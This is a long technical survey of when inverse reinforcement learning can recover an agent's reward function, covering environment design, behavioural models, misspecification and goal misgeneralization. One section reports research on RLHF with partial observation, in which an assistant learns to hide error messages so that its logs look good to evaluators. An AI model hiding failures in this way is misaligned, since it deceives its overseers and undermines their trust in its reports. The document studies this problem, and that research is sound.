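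The experiment used simulated agents on 10 × 10 grids in which the experimenter could place walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five others had a reward of 1, and the remaining 94 had 0. The discount factor was 0.8. Amin and Singh measured the estimate's largest error on any square and averaged the results over 20 simulations.

The lowest error from any single maze was above 5, across 100 random mazes and several settings of the rule that picks one reward function from the region. That is no better than guessing 5 for every square, which is never wrong by more than 5 but is useless for prediction.

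With 25 mazes and the agent's whole policy visible in each, the greedy method reached an average error of 0.27. The better of two methods for drawing mazes at random reached 0.97, an error the greedy method matched with only 16 mazes. The smaller rewards in this test are 1 and the empty squares are 0, so an error of 0.97 is almost enough to mistake one for the other, while an error of 0.27 usually is not.

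The experiment only approximated the greedy method in the proof. In each round it chose among ten random mazes, and it estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled reward functions. The final estimate also depended on a rule that favours reward functions with many zeros, which suits a test where 94 of 100 squares have no reward. The experiment shows that several mazes narrow down the reward function much more than one does, and that choosing the mazes carefully narrows it down faster, but it does not show how well the method would work with a real mouse.

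### What Amin and Singh added, and what they assumed

Amin and Singh credit Ng and Russell with proving that behaviour in a single environment cannot reveal a reward function. Amin and Singh's 2016 paper divides this ambiguity into two kinds and proves that an observer can remove one of them. They were arguing against the common view that the problem has no well-defined answer.

The proof works only if the agent behaves optimally, because a binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the agent in the table mistakenly takes the first gamble, the observer concludes that the reward is at most 0.5, never tests a higher value, and ends up with an estimate just below 0.5 instead of near 0.9. An agent that chooses wrongly 1% of the time would make about eight such mistakes over the 20 environments. Repeating every test would correct random mistakes, but would not help if the agent misjudges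 the same gamble every time.

The agent must also have the same reward function throughout. A mouse that has eaten in eleven mazes may want food less in the twelfth. An observer who combines the inequalities from all twelve could rule out both the hungry mouse's reward function and the full mouse's.

The observer also has to know what the states are. If an agent in the corridor is following the lamp, an observer who records only its position cannot write down the right reward function. When somebody moves the lamp, the agent's behaviour changes, and no set of rewards for the three squares explains the change. Choosing more environments helps only if the observer has included what the agent cares about in the states.

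The complete result requires a free choice of environments, which Amin and Singh thought unrealistic. When the choice is limited, they guarantee efficient use of the available environments, but some experimental ambiguity may remain.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this work to a learner that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. The person's own reward function stays the same throughout, and each task adds a reward that the learner knows. In parallel parking, for example, the known reward is for getting the car into the space, but the person also has an unwritten preference for not boxing in the neighbours.

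Suppose the observer leaves the corridor unchanged but adds a known reward for every step that ends in the middle square. An agent with the rewards (0, 0, 1) stops there only once the added reward exceeds 1, while an agent with (0, 0.9, 1) stops there once it exceeds 0.1. The observer can therefore tell these reward functions apart.

If the learner can choose both the environment and the payments, Amin and colleagues show that O(log(1/ε)) tasks are enough, however many states there are. They take one state as a reference and set its reward to 0. In every other state, the person can either stay or move permanently to the reference state. The learner adjusts the payment in each state, halving the range of possible rewards each time. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks give a precision of 0.01, even with a million states. Because the payments supply a scale, the learner no longer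 has to look for the best and worst states, and can also recover the units of the person's reward function. Only the constant background reward remains undetermined.

Payments cannot always identify the reward function in a fixed environment. If the person's actions do not affect which states they reach, the person will behave the same way whatever the learner pays. Amin and colleagues prove that suitable payments can identify the reward function if the available policies differ enough in how much time they spend in each state. Their measure of this difference also determines how precisely the reward function can be identified.

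A learner that works for somebody usually cannot choose its tasks, so in this version it proposes a policy for each task as it arrives. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε per step on average, the person counts a mistake and shows the learner what to do. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of possible reward functions and acts on the one at the centre. After a mistake, it rules out the reward functions on one side of a cut through the centre and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

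Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion. A small neighbourhood around the true reward function always survives, because functions that close to the truth could not have caused a loss above ε. The volume therefore cannot shrink forever, which limits the number of mistakes to

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of unknown rewards. For the corridor, with one square as the reference, d is 2 and the limit at ε = 0.01 is 76 mistakes. For 100 states it is about 164,000. These are worst cases, in which the tasks may come in the most awkward order possible. Amin and colleagues also prove that any method must sometimes make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), so much of the gap between 164,000 mistakes and seven chosen tasks comes from losing control over the tasks.

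A limit on the learner's mistakes does not guarantee that it will discover the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, while knowing almost nothing about what the person would want in other tasks. A long record without mistakes may only show that the tasks have been similar. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner has identified the reward function once no possible task could lead it into another mistake, but the learner cannot control which tasks it is given, so it may never reach that point.

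### Learning enough to act somewhere else

Later researchers have moved away from shrinking the region evenly, because some of the remaining ambiguity may concern squares that no sensible agent would visit in any available maze, and removing it would waste demonstrations. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by how much loss the learner's uncertainty could cause. The learner gives each candidate reward function a probability. For every available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under those probabilities, then gets a demonstration in the environment where this smallest loss is greatest.

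One experiment tested the method on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the agent always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner could never find the other two. Adding random walls did not solve the problem, and the walls sometimes blocked every route, so the learner could learn nothing from the demonstration. With three mazes chosen by expected loss and two demonstrations in each, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava.

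Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested harder tasks with continuous movement, using a maze and three simulated robot bodies. Each method received 50 demonstrations. They then trained new policies on the rewards each method had learned, in environments where it had received no demonstrations. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the expert's. The last column shows the results of copying the expert's actions without inferring any rewards.

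| Task | One environment | Several, picked at random | Several, picked by expected loss | Copied actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 | 22 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 | 130 |

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, most of the benefit came from seeing several environments, and the differences between random and deliberate choice are within the experimental noise. Deliberate choice made a clear difference in the maze and seems to have helped with Swimmer. The changes to Swimmer's body and to gravity barely affected which movements worked, so the policy that copied actions still worked and did better than every inferred reward function.

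More demonstrations from one environment did not make up for the lack of variety. In the continuous maze, the method confined to a single layout hardly improved with more demonstrations. The method that kept changing the layout improved steadily until it levelled off at about 65% of the expert's performance, after 25 demonstrations. Experimental unidentifiability predicts this difference, although the levelling off shows that other sources of error remained.

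How many environments an observer needs depends on how the agent behaves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the agent's reward function if its choices are random in a known way. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that a learned reward function can transfer to new environments even if it has not been fully identified, provided that the transition tables of the observed environments are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

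If demonstrations come from only one environment, the observer has to settle the ambiguity by assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) do this by fixing the average reward that a reference policy would receive in each state. They then study how best to use the resulting reward function in a different environment, for instance when drivers have given demonstrations on a test track and the car must drive in a city. The obvious method estimates the reward function and then treats it as known, so any estimation error carries over into the new policy. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so small errors of one important type largely cancel. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported their analysis. Their method makes better use of limited data, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption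 about the average rewards, and more demonstrations on the test track would not reveal the mistake.

An observer can also vary how other agents behave. Suppose rangers want to know what poachers are after so they can plan their patrols. If the rangers always patrol the same way, they learn only how poachers respond to that patrol. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games no single fixed policy for the first player reveals enough about the second player's rewards, even with unlimited observations. The first player may then keep choosing policies that fall short of the best by a fixed amount. The paper's method avoids this by deliberately varying the first player's policy, here the patrols. The guaranteed limit on the loss then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions.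 The paper also proves that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for choosing environments, an approach Kleine Buening and colleagues had tested without such guarantees. Their learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, because it cannot yet identify the informative ones. Once its estimate is good enough, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward function. After n rounds, the loss in the worst available environment is at most roughly proportional to 1/n, and this rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable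 reward function.

For environments outside the collection, the guarantee includes an extra error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because some features of the reward function may not affect behaviour in any environment in the collection. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the learner is wrong about that randomness, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the learner assumed.

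## What the observer must assume about how the agent chooses

Villin and colleagues' learner has to know how random the expert's choices are. Every IRL method needs an assumption of this kind, called a behavioural model, which specifies the policy that an agent with a given reward function will follow. The observer uses the model to infer the reward from the policy. Most methods use one of three models, according to Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

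Under the optimality model, the agent always takes an optimal action. Under Boltzmann rationality it makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more return are rarer. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards, and β is larger for a more reliable agent. The third model, maximal causal entropy, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Its choices are noisy too, but it includes future bonuses when it compares actions.

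A noisy agent's choices, like noisy comparisons, can show how strongly it prefers an action as well as which one it prefers.

### What noisy choices reveal

Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons, and neither changes its state. It presses the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. Under the bonus model, each probability is proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the button's reward and λ is the weight of the bonus. The difference between the rewards is then λ ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 if λ = 1. With that λ, the rewards (1, 0) and (6, 5) both fit, because only the difference affects the odds. An observer who doesn't know λ can't determine the size of the difference.

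With more than one state, the odds no longer compare rewards alone, because each action also affects the agent's future. Let f(s, a) be the expected reward for action a in state s, and let V(s) be the best total of rewards and bonuses from s onwards. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′)),

and the model gives

V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

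where the sum runs over the actions and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Taking logarithms in the last equation and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′)).

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V could be any function. Replacing V with any function v in the formula defines a reward function f. Under that reward function, exp((f + γ × average of v)/λ) equals π(a|s) × exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so summing over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), which means that v satisfies the equation for V. It is the only solution. If m is the largest amount by which another solution exceeds v, the equation implies m ≤ γm, so m cannot be positive, and the same argument rules out a solution that falls below v. An agent with this reward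 function therefore has v as its value function and follows the observed policy.

Counting gives the same answer. The observer must find nine rewards, one for each combination of square and action in the corridor. The policy supplies only six independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each square add to 1. That leaves three free numbers, one for each square.

The free part is again potential shaping, with v as the negative of the potential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in continuous settings, too, the only other ambiguity is in the rewards for steps that never happen. An observer can avoid the ambiguity in v only by choosing a v. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect choose a constant v, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

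### A second environment or a second discount factor

One agent in the two-state loop has no rewards, and another has only the shaping terms from the earlier table, such as 4.5 for crossing from A to B. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both agents choose each action half the time. At γ = 0.5, the first agent still does, but the second crosses from A to B 88% of the time and, once there, stays 88% of the time, because it now gives less weight to the lower future rewards from being at B.

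Observing the same reward function under two discount factors, or under two sets of transition probabilities, can therefore separate immediate rewards from the value of the future. Each environment gives its own formula for f. Setting the two formulas equal leaves a system of linear equations in which the only unknowns are the two value functions. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward function is identified up to a constant if

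w(s) − γ × (average of w(s′)) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (average of w̃(s′))

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment, in which the average uses that environment's transition probabilities.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁T₁ next to I − γ₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments, and they stack the resulting rows for all actions into one matrix. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. There are 2n unknown values, so this rank leaves one degree of freedom, the constant. The matrix for the two-state loop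 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 has rank 3, as required. A third expert adds another block of columns and raises the required rank to 3n − 1.

The estimate can still be poor when this test is passed. If the second discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the rank is still 3, but the agent with the shaped rewards crosses from A about 51.2% of the time instead of 50%. An observer would need several thousand observations to be reasonably sure of the difference. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant. Rolland and colleagues add that errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the rank misleading, and give a separate condition for that case.

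Sometimes the reward function cannot be identified however many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot affect. The agent may like or dislike sunshine, but its behaviour will be the same either way. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable makes the reward function unidentifiable even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. They note that these variables are common in economic models, and give customer demand and stock market movements as examples. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot affect the variable, but it would matter if somebody gave the learned reward function to a trader large enough to move the market.

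For many purposes, the observer does not need to identify the reward function fully. Bergerault and colleagues, for example, look for rewards that lead a player in a game to approximately the same responses to the other player, instead of trying to recover the player's exact rewards.

### Assumptions about the reward function

An observer who has only one environment can narrow the possibilities by assuming something about the reward function itself. In the corridor, it is enough to assume that the reward depends only on the square where a step ends.

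From the middle square, the three actions lead to three different squares, so the observer can infer from the odds how much the agent values arriving at each one, up to a common constant. The observer can use those values to compute V for every square, up to a constant, and then subtract γV from them to find the rewards. An optimal agent moves right from the middle whether its rewards are (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0.9, 1). With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a noisy agent moves right 77% of the time and stays 17% of the time under the first reward function, but moves right 56% and stays 36% under the second. If the model of the noise is right, the observer learns from one corridor what would take several with an optimal agent.

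Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that depend only on the state where a step begins, provided the agent's actions influence the next state in enough different ways. Rolland and colleagues show that the same condition determines whether two discount factors are enough in a fixed environment.

A deadline can also help the observer identify the reward function. Suppose that the reward function stays the same throughout, the task ends after a fixed number of steps, and the observer knows the reward for the final state. On the last step no unknown future value remains, so the odds between actions in each square depend only on immediate rewards. On earlier steps they also depend on the value of the remaining steps. Cao and colleagues prove that d + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward function up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the agent can stay put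 at the start, and it can reach every state within d moves. Three steps are therefore enough for an agent that starts at the left of the corridor, although the observer has to watch many runs to estimate the probabilities.

Another common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Rolland and colleagues adapt their rank condition to this case and show that a smaller set of features makes identification easier. If no weighted sum of the features equals a nonzero constant, even the reward's additive constant can be identified.

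Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose reward function may change during the task. This makes the ambiguity much worse, because a different reward function could apply at every step. They choose the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward function can explain the policy. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes. They also consider rewards built from as few unknown features as possible, a harder problem that they solve approximately.

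Choosing the simplest explanation is a good rule if rewards rarely change, but the data do not confirm that they do. A person whose tastes changed twice may behave in a way that a single change could explain. The same caution applies to other ways of picking one reward function from the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one by least squares and proves how accurately it can be estimated from a finite amount of data. More data brings the estimate closer to the selected reward function, which need not be the agent's own.

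### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, but nobody knows this about people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the observer has to infer this as well. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the observed policy.

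Every reward function then fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs what the agent was seen to do. For an agent that always moves right in the corridor, the observer could accept any of these explanations:

| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best action | 1 for the right-hand square, 0 elsewhere | The agent wants to be on the right |
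| Looks ahead and picks the worst action | −1 for the right-hand square, 0 elsewhere | The agent hates being on the right and always defeats itself |
| Moves right whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere | The agent has no preferences |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for other actions | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving right, 0 for other actions | The agent hates everything it does |

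Amin and Singh's remedy of choosing more environments does not help here. The agent in the first row and the self-defeating agent in the second both go to the right-hand square in the rewired corridor and in the slippery one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore present this as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to Amin and Singh's two.

When every reward function fits the agent's behaviour, a helper acting on the agent's behalf can't guarantee low regret either. A policy's regret is the gap between its return and the best return achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, in which Everitt and colleagues proved that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. The helper can't use the agent's behaviour to rule out that reward function.

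Scientists usually choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last three rows of the table can be written down from the policy with only a few more instructions, so they are close to the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the pairs in the first two rows are almost as simple as each other.

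These results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Somebody could design a language in which the right answer is a single character, but only by already knowing that answer. Preferring simpler explanations still fails to identify the right answer when the observer counts running time as well as program length. It also fails when the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex, because an observer could use one degenerate explanation in half the states and another in the rest.

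The degenerate pairs are provably about as simple as any explanation can be. A preference for simplicity favours them over the true pair only if the true pair is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. In one experiment they discuss, reminding people of the last digits of their social security number affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify the size of every such bias and include judgements that the behaviour does not supply. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which of their own choices were rational.

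This is persuasive evidence that a reasonable account is long, but people's disagreements about rationality don't prove that no short rule could produce one. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on a conjecture. Even if the true explanation were among the simplest, its exact opposite would be too.

### Ways to choose between the explanations

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. The two call them normative assumptions and suggest building a small set of them into IRL.

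The observer could assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This would rule out the self-defeating agents in the table, but not the agent that wants to do exactly what it does. Ruling out that agent requires a different assumption, such as that people care about where their actions lead. If the observer accepted that people want to do exactly what they do, a person could never make a mistake, and somebody who paid too much for chocolate because of a social security number would have got what they wanted.

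Other researchers have modelled particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This can help when a person's mistakes are systematic. Suppose a commuter takes a slow road every day because she wrongly believes that a bridge is closed. Random mistakes would average out, but she makes the same one every day, so an observer who assumes random noise becomes more and more confident that she likes the slow road. An observer whose model allows for false beliefs can consider that she is wrong about the bridge. However, the observer must still assume which biases are possible, and any bias left out will look like a preference.

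A less restrictive method starts from a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. The method assumes that the true planner is near the starting point, which excludes agents that always defeat themselves.

The observer can also look for evidence other than behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two reward functions are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could inspect the program to see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

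This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent. A variable labelled as the chance of winning might hold something else, and a brain has no labels. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but the observer would have to assume that she is not trying to lose by a method that always fails.

The choice of explanation also affects how a system meant to help people will treat them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they must really like those products. The same purchases also fit a different split between planner and reward, in which the adverts overrode what people wanted.

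### How much a slightly wrong model can mislead

If no behavioural model of a person is exactly right, the observer needs to know how much a small error in the model affects the learned reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023) determine which errors are harmless, both for an observer who only needs the learned reward function to have the right optimal policies and for one who needs it to rank all policies correctly.

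| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximal causal entropy | At least a wrong weight for the bonus; the full set has no simple description | A wrong weight for the bonus only |

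Boltzmann rationality is by far the safest of the three models for someone who only wants the best policy. But none of them is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising. Researchers often choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

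In that paper, Skalse and Abate counted any difference in the optimal policies or the ranking as a failure, and presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer. A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that it might not. They used the distance that runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, an observer who allows all reward functions cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of the transition probabilities.

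The reason is that a shaping term built for the wrong discount factor leaves some reward over. Suppose a person in the two-state loop is indifferent to everything and has γ = 0.9, but the observer believes that γ = 0.89. Any shaping term built for 0.89 then seems to the observer to fit the person's behaviour. A term with a potential of 500 at B leaves a penalty of 5 for every step that ends at B. A robot trained on this reward with γ = 0.9 would avoid B, although the person is indifferent to it.

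Small errors in the observed policy can also mislead the observer. In the state with two buttons, the agent presses the first button 50.25% of the time if its reward is higher by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if its reward is lower by 0.01. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point could get the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behavioural model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, policies can be arbitrarily close while the reward functions behind them are almost opposite. Requiring the reward function to have a certain overall size does not prevent this, because a large shaping term can meet the requirement while the real preference stays tiny.

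Like the earlier results about changed environments, these are worst cases. Skalse and Abate suggest that observers might avoid some of them by considering only a limited set of reward functions, as long as the set includes the true one. They conclude that anyone who uses IRL to learn what people want should check the result carefully and combine it with other data.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

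In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chat assistants, human evaluators compare examples of a system's behaviour, and an algorithm learns a reward function from their choices. If the evaluators see everything and their mistakes follow the standard model of noisy choice, their choices determine the return of every example up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what happened and have to guess the rest.

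In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without that instruction. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, and the evaluator's choices imply an average return of 6. The returns could be 6 in both cases, or 0 without the instruction and 12 with it. A system trained on the second pair learns to hide errors, even though the algorithm modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

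In the general case, let G be the list of returns for every possible course of events, and let each row of a matrix B contain the evaluator's beliefs after one possible observation. The evaluator's choices depend only on the product BG, so G + G′ fits them just as well as G if BG′ = 0 and some reward function could produce G′. Lang and colleagues prove that the only other ambiguity is an additive constant. Unlike potential shaping, adding G′ can change which policy is best.

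In another example, the ambiguity disappears because the return must be a sum of rewards for individual states. The assistant can install a package with a short log or a long one, and the evaluator dislikes long logs. A silent log may mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant skipped it. The evaluator's beliefs alone would leave some returns undetermined, but no reward function over states could produce the alternative returns.

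Ordinary RLHF treats evaluators as if they saw everything, so it trains the system to look good to them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is not truly optimal, and the best policy would have looked worse to the evaluators, then at least one of two things happens. The evaluators overestimate the system's performance more than they would under the best policy, or the system gives up some return to correct an underestimate, as a student does by spending a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

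Lang and colleagues tested the alternative with simulated evaluators in four versions of the software examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. An algorithm that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the feedback left some ambiguity according to the theory, and they attribute that success to luck.

Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. A wrong discount factor is a much more serious problem. But the observer still has to find out roughly what the evaluators believe about the things they did not see, and people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features they care about.

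## How correlated features leave a trained agent's objective open

In forward reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward function, so nobody has to infer it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argued in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a similar ambiguity still arises, because training an agent on a reward function does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

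One example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives any reward. A program generates a new layout for every level, but in the training levels the coin always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The intended objective is to collect the coin. Getting to the right-hand end is a proxy objective, because it favours the same behaviour in training but different behaviour if the coin lies somewhere else. Suppose the coin is moved and an agent still dodges the enemies, but runs past the coin to the far wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new level but its objective does not.

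The reward function in this example is correct, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on it, even though the agent was trained with it. When a designer writes a faulty reward function, by contrast, the agent can score well while doing something unwanted.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the claim has three premises (1, 2 and 4) and two conclusions:

1. Training selects a policy by the return it earns on the training levels.
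2. Some proxy objective favours the same behaviour on those levels as the intended objective does.
3. So the returns give training no reason to prefer a policy that pursues the intended objective to one that pursues the proxy.
4. On some other levels, the two objectives favour different behaviour.
5. So what the trained agent does on those other levels depends on something besides the reward.

The claim about selection describes how most methods work. The policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and the training algorithm changes those numbers so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. This calculation does not depend on whether the network represents coins, walls or neither. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) note that training often includes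 a little selection on the inside of the network, such as a penalty on large parameters, but this selection is very coarse. This step of the argument would not apply to a method that could read a network's objective and reward the right one, but they thought such methods were out of reach when they wrote.

Langosco and colleagues regard the existence of a suitable proxy as a weak assumption, since a complicated environment contains many things that correlate with success. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, for example, yet people tend to care more about food and love. Langosco and colleagues also require the training levels to vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere. Otherwise, the agent tends to memorise a sequence of button presses and gets stuck on a new level instead of competently pursuing the wrong thing. They consider both conditions necessary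 for goal misgeneralization, but not sufficient.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters that both do well in training but produce different behaviour in a later test. Which one training reaches depends on chance, such as the random numbers used to initialise the network, and on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This bias may favour the coin, in which case the designer gets the right agent without having done anything to ensure it.

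### Two features that always coincide

We can make the ambiguity exact with two features. Let c equal 1 on the step when the agent reaches the coin and 0 on every other step, and let e do the same for the right-hand end. Now consider every reward function of the form

w_c × c + w_e × e,

where w_c and w_e are fixed weights. The intended objective has the weights (1, 0), ignoring its scale, and the proxy has (0, 1). In training the coin lies at the end, so c and e are equal on every step, and the reward is

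(w_c + w_e) × c.

If the weights have a positive sum, this is the intended reward multiplied by a positive number, so every such pair of weights ranks all policies in the same order, from best to worst, on every training level. More training levels of the same kind do not narrow down the weights, because c and e are equal on those too.

On a new level, different pairs can make different actions optimal. Suppose the coin lies two steps to the agent's left and the right-hand end is four steps to its right, and the level is over when the agent reaches either. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the coin is worth 0.9 × w_c and going to the end is worth 0.9³ × w_e, or about 0.73 × w_e.

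| Weights (coin, end) | Reward for finishing a training level | Value of going to the coin | Value of going to the end | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | Coin |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | Coin |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.44 | End |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | End |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 2.70 | −1.46 | Coin |

These agents differ in ways that don't show in training. An agent with equal weights makes the right choice here, but it would head for the end if the two distances were swapped. The agent in the last row always prefers the coin, but it would rather stand still forever than touch the end of a level with no coin in it.

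More than two features may be correlated. Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent might be heading for a tall wall that faces left, since every training level ends with one. Adding a weight for the wall increases the ambiguity, because training still fixes only the sum of the weights.

When features coincide perfectly in training, no algorithm that learns only from the rewards can work out which one the designer meant. Suppose two designers use the same network, algorithm and random numbers, but one writes a program that rewards touching the coin and the other writes a program that rewards reaching the right-hand end. Both programs give the same reward on every step of training, so the two runs are identical and end with the same network. On the level in the table, one designer wants this network to go left and the other wants it to go right, so it cannot do what both want.

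The designers would have to change something other than these rewards to get different agents. For instance, they could choose different networks, describe the task to the agent in words, or train on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

### When a few training levels separate the objectives

Features in real training are rarely perfectly correlated. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study the case where the intended objective and a proxy differ on a small share of training levels. They sort levels into two types.

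A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is also optimal for the intended objective. Every ordinary CoinRun training level is non-distinguishing. Training on such a level can never penalise an agent that pursues the proxy well.

For C ≥ 0, a level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret above C under the intended objective, where regret is the shortfall from the best return. If the best return is 1 and going straight to the right-hand end misses the coin and earns 0, the regret is 1, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 1.

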